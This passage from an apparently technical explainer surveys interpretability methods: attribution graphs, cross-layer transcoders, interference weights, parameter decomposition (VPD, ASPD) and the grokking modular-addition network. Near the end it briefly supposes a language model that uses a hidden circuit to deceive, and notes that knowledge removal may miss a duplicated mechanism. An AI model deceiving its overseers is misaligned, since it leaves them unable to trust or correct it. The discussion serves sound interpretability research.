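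The graphs also contain only active features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of Haiku answering a question about Michael Jordan would omit the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires knowing which prompts to compare, and tens of millions of features are inactive on any given prompt.

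To test whether the connections are real, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' rankings of these effects were fairly accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader test, they disturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way. The two models' responses still pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries did not help.

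### Skipping steps

The feature that makes CLT circuits short can also remove steps that the network really takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network of two MLP layers. It takes four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and checks whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), which equals 1 when *a* is true and *b* is false, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has a single neuron,

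$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

where *e* to *h* are the outputs of the first four. It equals 1 only if both conditions hold.

A CLT trained on this network predicted both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Some of its first-layer features each activated on one complete combination of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this CLT therefore shows the answer coming straight from the inputs, with no intermediate results. But removing the second-layer neuron from the real network leaves it unable to produce the answer.

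The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2. If four separate features each write one vector of length 1, their lengths add up to 4. An early feature that writes to many layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features.

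A 2026 write-up of the same research reports possible signs of this in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of a CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers. Both results fit the theory but don't prove it, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models. One reader objected that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models can multiply any numbers correctly by different methods, and that the tool is meant to show which method a model uses.

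Ordinary transcoders do not remove the trade-off. On a test prompt, their average path length was 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). On the patent-examiner line, their replacement score was 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the CLT.

### Why attention goes where it does

The first graphs held attention fixed, so they showed what information attention heads moved but not why the heads attended where they did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traced Haiku's answer, "Sally", back to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show how the heads found that word.

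Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Before a head turns its scores into proportions, its score for a pair of positions comes from multiplying the two residual-stream vectors together through a fixed matrix, *W<sub>QK</sub>*. If SAE features describe both vectors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

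$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \,\big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>* are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and *b<sub>j</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are those of a feature at the position it might attend to. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for every head, so the researchers look at the largest. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from those heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted common aunt names instead.

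When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing yellow with red in the inputs to these heads changed Haiku's answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to help it check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Discoveries like this make comprehensive methods attractive, since nobody had gone looking for a head that detects clashes.

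Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carried each connection, but the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. This gave up the main advantage of transcoders, which is that effects through the MLPs are linear. The method also explains only the score a position receives, and finding out why competing positions scored lower takes manual work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) similarly breaks down attention scores in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, using small subspaces that it finds by contrasting inputs.

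### Weights that apply to every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues describe the ultimate aim of circuit research as finding units and connections that people can interpret and that hold on every input. They say that their graphs, each of which covers a single prompt, fall short of this aim. Combining the graphs is hard because features are often too specific. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

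Transcoders do provide connections that don't depend on the prompt. The global weight, or virtual weight, from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s\to\ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

*V<sub>st</sub>* measures how closely everything *s* writes before *t*'s layer matches what *t* reads. On any prompt, the edge from *s* to *t* at the same token position is *a<sub>s</sub>V<sub>st</sub>* plus any contribution through attention.

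For arithmetic, the researchers could interpret these weights. They gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Features for the numbers feed "lookup table" features. One of these is for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the answer, and for 36 + 59 the two routes together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

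Even in this simple domain, people mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text. They thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, and corrected the label only after plotting its activation on every sum.

Elsewhere, most global weights have been hard to make sense of, and the geometry of superposition explains why. Suppose again that five features are stored as arrows in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and that the next layer should copy each one. The intended weights are 1 from each feature to its own copy and 0 to the other four. But all the copies are computed from the same plane, so a feature's actual weights are 1 to its own copy, 0.31 to two others and −0.81 to the remaining two. Only five of the 25 weights are intended, and the other 20 are side effects of storing five features in two dimensions.

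Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these side effects interference weights. They write that the main reason for studying single prompts was to avoid these weights, since most features are inactive on a single prompt and cannot interfere. They think interference may be the fundamental obstacle to explaining whole models. In their more realistic toy networks, useful and spurious weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. Measuring what happens when each weight is removed would work in principle, but for a CLT with 30 million features it would mean testing hundreds of trillions of pairs.

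Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore interference, but they aren't fully convinced. The interfering connections change what the model computes, and some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail.

A cheaper filter uses how often two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each global weight by a factor based on activations over many texts:

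$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and 𝔼 is an average over the texts. If two features are never active together, the TWERA between them is zero. For a feature that promotes names of games, this filter removed many unrelated connections. But it also removes any connection through which one feature reliably turns another off, because the two are never active together. A complete map would need such connections to explain why Haiku doesn't say "I can't answer" when asked about Michael Jordan.

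Some strong global weights correspond to real effects. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compared global weights with the connections in the graph for the prompt "The team completed all" and found two of the strongest global weights in that graph.

### Interference in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested how far filtering could go, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all 331 million global weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

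One of these weights connects "IN" to "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. Other parts of the model outweigh it, so the model can still complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after "IN".

The researchers measured each weight's "effectiveness", or how much it changes the output probabilities. For samples of weights, they also measured "helpfulness", or how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and many others had almost no effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

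That still leaves about 50 million weights to explain a model with 2.9 million parameters. A better filter wouldn't solve the problem, because nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that the best 2.4% of weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit, and that reaching 99% takes about 45 million. The estimate adds up the benefits of weights tested one at a time, so removing many together could do more damage than estimated.

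Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient. They suspect that the remaining problem is the choice of units. A computation that needs thousands of weights between individual tokens might need only a few between groups such as "tokens that end a word" and "tokens that begin one". If so, researchers can't identify all the parts first and connect them afterwards, because the connections help determine which parts are the right ones.

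Another option is to make the network's connections sparse by training it with most weights at zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found evidence that the small circuits people extract from such models may not match how the models compute.

### An attribution graph is not a computation graph

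An attribution graph records how strongly the parts of a network influenced one another on one input. Comprehensive interpretability sets out to explain the network's computation graph, which is a procedure that someone could follow on a new input to obtain the output. Better features and cleaner weights would not remove this difference.

The network for absolute values shows how much this leaves open. When *x* is −3, the input contributes 3 to the second neuron, which contributes 3 to the output. The first neuron is inactive and does not appear. Three different networks would produce this same graph:

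| Function | Output for −3 | Output for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) | 3 | 5 |
| ReLU(−*x*) | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x*) | 3 | −5 |

Every number in the graph is correct, and it still doesn't determine what the network will do with 5.

In a full graph from circuit tracing, the edges into each feature add up to that feature's input on the prompt used to make the graph. After pruning, the sums are no longer exact. Another prompt would have different active features, attention patterns and error terms, which the graph doesn't contain. The replacement model can run on any text, but it is a different network from the original model and often gives different answers.

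Bushnaq and colleagues make the same distinction about their own attribution graphs, which connect pieces of a model's weights. They say that the graphs do not yet explain the computation, because the graphs leave out how the pieces interact at each nonlinearity. The graphs' edges also come from gradients, which can give a very inaccurate estimate of an influence. Suppose an attention head scores two positions 10 and 0, so that the first receives 99.995% of its attention. Based on the gradient, lowering the 10 to 0 would reduce this share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the share would actually fall to 50%.

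Even a graph for every prompt might not explain the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for each training example, chosen so that it alone reproduces the model's output on that example. Each explanation would be short and perfectly accurate, but together they would form a lookup table with no information about how the model works or what it would do with a new text. Explanations of single inputs add up to an explanation of the model only if the parts that explain one input still give the right output when the parts used for other inputs are also switched on.

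## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find parts that researchers can combine in this way. It divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into pieces called parameter components. The components add up to the network's weights, and only a few should matter for any one input.

Unlike transcoders, parameter components keep the original attention heads, neurons and nonlinear steps. Switching some components off gives the same network different weights.

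Dan Braun and four colleagues introduced this approach in early 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component was a full set of weights that took as much memory as the network itself, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components would count as active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, instead used small pieces of single weight matrices and tested whether a piece mattered by removing pieces in random amounts. SPD was still mainly a method for toy models. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported decomposing a small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds worst-case removals and one more penalty to SPD. Lee Sharkey, whose 2023 essay defined comprehensive interpretability, worked on all three methods.

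### Subcomponents and a remainder

VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term *U<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. When an activation vector *h* reaches the full matrix, the subcomponent computes the number *V<sub>c</sub>·h* and adds that multiple of *U<sub>c</sub>* to the output. For example, if *V<sub>c</sub>* is (1, 0, 1), *U<sub>c</sub>* is (0, 2) and *h* is (3, 5, 1), then *V<sub>c</sub>·h* is 4 and the subcomponent adds (0, 8). In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the matrix leading into a layer's neurons has about 2.4 million entries, while 3,840 numbers specify one of its subcomponents.

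A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. If a network stores five features as directions in a plane, a matrix that takes that plane as input can still have a separate subcomponent for each feature.

The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Including it keeps the sum exact throughout training, which shrinks Δ towards zero.

### Which parts matter for an input

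A second network, trained at the same time, gives every subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. If *g* is 0, removing the subcomponent wholly or partly should not change the model's output, whereas if *g* is 1, removing it should.

This second network takes in the original model's activations from all layers and can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly nineteen times the 28 million it helps to decompose. Nobody has explained how it works, so VPD can predict that a part matters for an input without showing why.

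To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and runs the model with the masked weights. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 whatever *r* is, so the subcomponent stays fully on. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r* and can take any value. The remainder always has an importance of 0. If the importances are right, the output should stay the same for every possible choice of the *r*'s.

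Nobody can try every combination, so VPD chooses values of *r* in two ways. It draws each *r* at random, and it also uses adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts the *r*'s step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Random draws can easily miss a harmful combination. If the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents all fall below a tenth of their normal strength, random draws would produce that combination about once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries, but an optimiser might reach it by lowering all 20 a little at a time.

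Testing many combinations also reveals subcomponents that cancel each other. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some number and another subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, so a method that only removed all the seemingly unneeded subcomponents together could treat both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the result by 5, so VPD has to mark both as important.

### The five losses

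Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The adversarial and random terms have the same form. They measure how far the masked model's output is from the original's, averaged over *B* texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\; f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big)$$

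Here *f*(*x* | *W*) is the model's output on text *x* with weights *W*, and *W*′(*r*) is the masked weights. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A divergence of 0.83 means the original model typically gives its likely tokens about 2.3 times as much probability as the masked model does.

Taken alone, these two terms would allow VPD to mark everything as important. The importance term therefore charges for every importance above zero, at every token *t* in every text *b*:

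$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t}\sum_{c} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in a text, and the sum over *c* covers the subcomponents of all the matrices. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance value of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the sum at the start and about 0.4 at the end, so the penalty for leaving many subcomponents slightly important becomes large.

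The frequency term charges extra for subcomponents that matter often:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t}\sum_{c} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2\!\Big(1 + \sum_{b',t'} g_{b',t',c}^{\,p}\Big)$$

The frequency term is included because a single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent is fully important at 1,000 positions, 500 for each job. Splitting it in two would leave the importance term unchanged, because the total would still be 1,000. But the sum in the frequency term would fall from about 9,970 to 8,970, so training favours the split.

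The last term is the average squared size of the remainder's entries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where the sum runs over all the matrices and *N* is the number of weights in them. The coefficients β<sub>1</sub> to β<sub>5</sub> were 0.5, 0.5, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 10 million. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the penalties partly by trial and error and don't claim that they are the best ones.

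### A four-layer model in 10,000 pieces

The model has 67 million weights. The researchers decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold 28 million of them, and left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these 9,972, or 2.1%, mattered at any one token.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
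|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% shows that little is lost by dropping the remainder, but it doesn't score the explanation, because all of the subcomponents are on at every token. The 11.8% is closer to such a score, since it comes from running the model with only the parts that VPD marks as important. Bushnaq and colleagues could have raised it to nearly 100% by training on exactly that ablation, but they consider this a form of cheating, because the parts could then fit the test without matching how the model works. The 11.8% is also for the whole model, whereas the sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% of GPT-4's compute replaced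 activations at only one layer.

The results are worse under adversarial ablation. The output diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts evidently makes the model far worse than guessing.

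Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. When each method used its usual training, VPD harmed the model's performance less for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared once the transcoders, like VPD, were trained on the model's final output. One set of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 in the conditions it had trained for, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs included errors from transcoders in earlier layers. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all the conditions tested.

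VPD also covers attention, which lists of neurons leave out. A head's attention scores depend on a query matrix, applied at the position that attends, and a key matrix, applied at the positions it might attend to. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent make several heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. The heads seemed to pick up largely different information from those tokens. A researcher studying one head at a time would have described parts of this mechanism several times.

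### Six parts or 150?

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and recalculated which ones mattered for this prediction. They found a set of six that could produce "her" with all the others switched off. The set grew to 150 when it also had to produce "her" under random and adversarial ablation of the others.

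The six subcomponents form two routes. One carries information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. Removing the final subcomponent on this route from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other route responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The interpretation is imperfect because one subcomponent on the first route is active in scientific text as well as for women's names.

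On their own, the six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But when an adversary could partly switch on the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the answer, but they don't include the parts that keep the rest of the model from predicting something else. Under the same adversarial ablation, the set of 150 gave "her" a probability of 0.443. The researchers did not try to explain all 150.

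The corresponding set for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the princess's set. The smaller set again had six. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the prince's six parts, the model predicted "his", which suggests that male pronouns are the model's default.

These results also matter for circuit discovery in general, because most methods look for a small set of parts that reproduces an output. The post announcing VPD, *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says that the need for adversarial ablation casts some doubt on most published subnetworks. Like the six parts, a circuit with high faithfulness may give the right answer, sometimes more confidently than the model, and still omit most of what the model does to reach it.

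### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, researchers should be able to change what the model does by changing the direction it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that matters at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely for colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces:

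$$W' = W - \Big(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)V_c^{\top}$$

Here *u<sub>o</sub>* is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the negative value of *V<sub>c</sub>·h* on emoticons.

The edit worked, though not as well as ordinary training with enough data. The researchers compared it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit is still evidence that they understood what this subcomponent does, since they worked out the change from its role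 instead of fitting it to examples.

### Why parts must be removable in any combination

Explanations that are each exactly right for one input can give the wrong output when combined. For example, a network might have a single weight, 2, which doubles its input, and a dataset containing only the inputs 1 and 3. Someone could split the weight into three components: a weight of 2 for the input 1, another weight of 2 for the input 3, and a weight of −2 that neither input needs. The components sum to the original weight, and each input gets the right output, 2 or 6, from its own component alone. But if both positive components are on, the input 1 gives 4 instead of 2.

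Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a lookup table that applies the same trick to a real model. It has an invented component θ<sub>*x*</sub> for each training text *x*, plus one leftover component that makes them all sum to the model's weights. Someone could build this table without examining the model's internals.

VPD's losses penalise such a table because an ablation can set unimportant parts to any strength between 0 and 1. In the doubling network, the component for 3 is marked as unimportant when the input is 1, so an ablation can leave it fully on, which makes the output wrong. A single component of 2, marked as important for both inputs, passes every test.

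The same rule lets explanations combine. Suppose the parts in a set *S*<sub>1</sub> explain the model's output on *x*<sub>1</sub>, and those in *S*<sub>2</sub> explain its output on *x*<sub>2</sub>. On *x*<sub>1</sub>, any part that belongs only to *S*<sub>2</sub> is unimportant, so it can be on or off. Switching on both sets should therefore leave both outputs about right:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2}\theta_i\Big), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_2}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

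The larger sets for the princess and prince prompts together contain 215 different parts. With all 215 on and everything else off, the model should still predict "her" for the princess prompt and "his" for the prince prompt. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations of single prompts into explanations of behaviours, such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model.

The rule also discourages feature splitting, since narrow copies of a general mechanism would interfere with one another when several were active. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them by a stricter count. With transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

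VPD finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves differ between runs with different random seeds. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched subcomponents across runs, the average similarity was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and untrained subcomponents score 0.13. Ordinary transcoders, trained layer by layer, scored 0.81. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a complete list of its mechanisms would be one of several possible ones.

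### When an adversary is too strict

VPD's explanations combine only if they survive ablation well enough, and the divergence of 40.2 suggests that they don't. But Bushnaq and colleagues argue that surviving every possible ablation is not the right goal.

The difficulty comes from superposition. Suppose a layer contains 1,000 circuits that a particular input doesn't use, and each adds a stray 0.01 or −0.01 to the same number. The signs are random, so together they usually add only about 0.3, which the model can tolerate. An adversary could remove the negative circuits and keep the roughly 500 positive ones, for a total of about 5. If that changed the output, strict adversarial robustness would require VPD to mark many of the 1,000 as important, although the model hardly uses any of them, and a short explanation would be impossible.

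Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the unused circuits contribute slightly to the computation. Leaving them out makes the explanation slightly unfaithful but far shorter, and they think this is usually worth it. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically perform. For example, a developer might remove the parts that matter for biology and want the model to behave normally on everything else. That choice of parts is unlikely to match the random interference on unrelated text.

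For this reason, their main test makes the adversary use the same *r*'s for all 128 texts in a batch, so it has to find general weaknesses instead of exploiting accidents in one text. The divergence still reached 40.2, so random interference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the researchers suspect that much more robust decompositions are possible. For the princess prompt, the adversary worked on only that one text, so some of the 150 parts may be there only to guard against interference.

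### An 8-billion-parameter model, one matrix at a time

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They call it activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It learns a sparse autoencoder together with a set of rank-one weight components, one for each feature. A component is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. For an input *x* to the matrix *W*, training minimises

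$$\Big\lVert Wx - \sum_c s_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert R - \hat R \rVert^2$$

where *s<sub>c</sub>* is 1 or 0, *R* is the activation that the autoencoder reads and *R̂* is its reconstruction. The first term compares the result with the matrix's own output. VPD's main losses compare only the final output of the whole model, which gives a less direct signal about any single matrix.

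Cao and colleagues decomposed a single matrix in Qwen-3-8B, the attention output matrix in layer 17. To test whether people could understand the components, they gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one that belonged to another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 62% and 20%. They also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen, when they did this with ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. With VPD, it was 0.9 times as concentrated.

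These results are the closest thing to an outside test of VPD, and they conflict with the announcement's statement that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. But Cao and colleagues, who ran the test, were proposing a competing method, and they applied VPD to one matrix at a time instead of a whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues tried giving VPD a term for the matrix's own output and ignoring its weakest importances, but its scores on the larger models stayed near chance.

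ASPD gets its better scores partly by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Its components need not add up to the original weights, and it isn't trained with components that should be off partly on. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and left them out because they had mixed or harmful effects on their measures, but those measures don't test whether explanations combine. In the doubling network, separate components for the inputs 1 and 3 would satisfy the first term of ASPD's loss perfectly. A transcoder is a special case of ASPD, as Cao and colleagues point out, so the known problems of transcoders may well apply to ASPD too.

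They decomposed a whole model, GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components for its 72 matrices. In the circuit that picks "Mary" over "John", they found components for repeated names and for induction that feed the S-inhibition heads, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. Removing one query component and one key component from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. Some components were less specific than expected. One responded to any token after a name, but the task requires identifying the token after "John".

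### Decomposing only what some inputs use

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation differently, by splitting up only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in the remainder. They also train on ordinary text, keeping the remainder fully on for it, so that the parts they find interfere as little as possible with other inputs. They recovered 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, using about 7% of the computation that fully decomposing the same model had required.

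They also gave the strongest demonstration so far that such parts can be edited. Many Python programs contain the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, they swapped the directions written by two pairs of subcomponents specific to these lines. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is better evidence than the emoticon edit because the training does not reward parts for working after a swap, and these were the only two pairs they tried.

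The parts depend on which inputs the researchers choose. On the same two Python prompts, the four-layer model used 77 subcomponents in the targeted decomposition and 1,708 in the full one. Two parts that are always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one, so a set of targeted decompositions would not simply add up to a full one.

### Duplicates and circuits that are always on

A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism can involve several, so researchers need a way to group subcomponents. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, William Mayner tested ten grouping rules on 20 toy decompositions whose correct groups were known. Mayner reports that grouping subcomponents that matter at the same time scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A rule based on how subcomponents affect the output, which he had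 expected to do best, scored −0.01. Grouping subcomponents that matter at the same time also did better than the alternatives on the four-layer language model, though nobody knows the correct groups there. It failed on a separate set of artificial examples, where the correct groups were unrelated to which subcomponents mattered at the same time.

Even adversarial ablation can miss duplicated mechanisms. Suppose two attention heads copy the same token and either one is enough. VPD can mark the first as important and the second as unimportant, and no ablation will reveal the mistake, because the first head always stays on. The penalties encourage this, since they are lower when one part is marked important than when two are. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with duplicated mechanisms and found that their decomposition missed many of them. They also saw signs of missing duplicates in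 the CSS decomposition, though not in the one for the Python prompts in the 12-layer model. They add that no one has solved the problem for full decompositions either. Someone who relied on VPD to delete dangerous knowledge might remove one copy and leave another working.

A reader of the announcement raised a different worry, that VPD depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding may be useful at almost every token. The reader suggested that a circuit for deceptive behaviour might matter at one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but far more often in a finished model that was using it to deceive. One of the researchers replied on LessWrong that VPD had found the two subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens, even though they matter at nearly every token. But the researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits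 in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token.

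## Networks small or simple enough to explain in full

Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 parts to explain how a four-layer language model predicted one pronoun. Researchers have come much closer to fully explaining networks that do a single simple task, although one with only 432 parameters has still not been fully explained.

### Addition on a circle

The standard example is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (17 for 50 and 80). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

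The network does the sum by rotation. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, a pointer that moves *a* marks and then *b* marks stops at the right answer, because it starts again from 0 whenever it completes a circle. The network uses several dials at once, and on dial *k* the pointer moves *k* marks for each unit of the input. The embedding matrix, which turns each input into a vector, supplies the pointer's coordinates, cos(*w<sub>k</sub>a*) and sin(*w<sub>k</sub>a*), where *w<sub>k</sub>* is 2π*k*/113. If θ and φ are the pointer's angles for the two inputs, the attention and MLP layers combine their coordinates using the identity

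$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

and a similar one for the sine. The output weights then give each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where the α's are constants. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. The network used five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single dial would leave near-ties. With *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one only 1.4.

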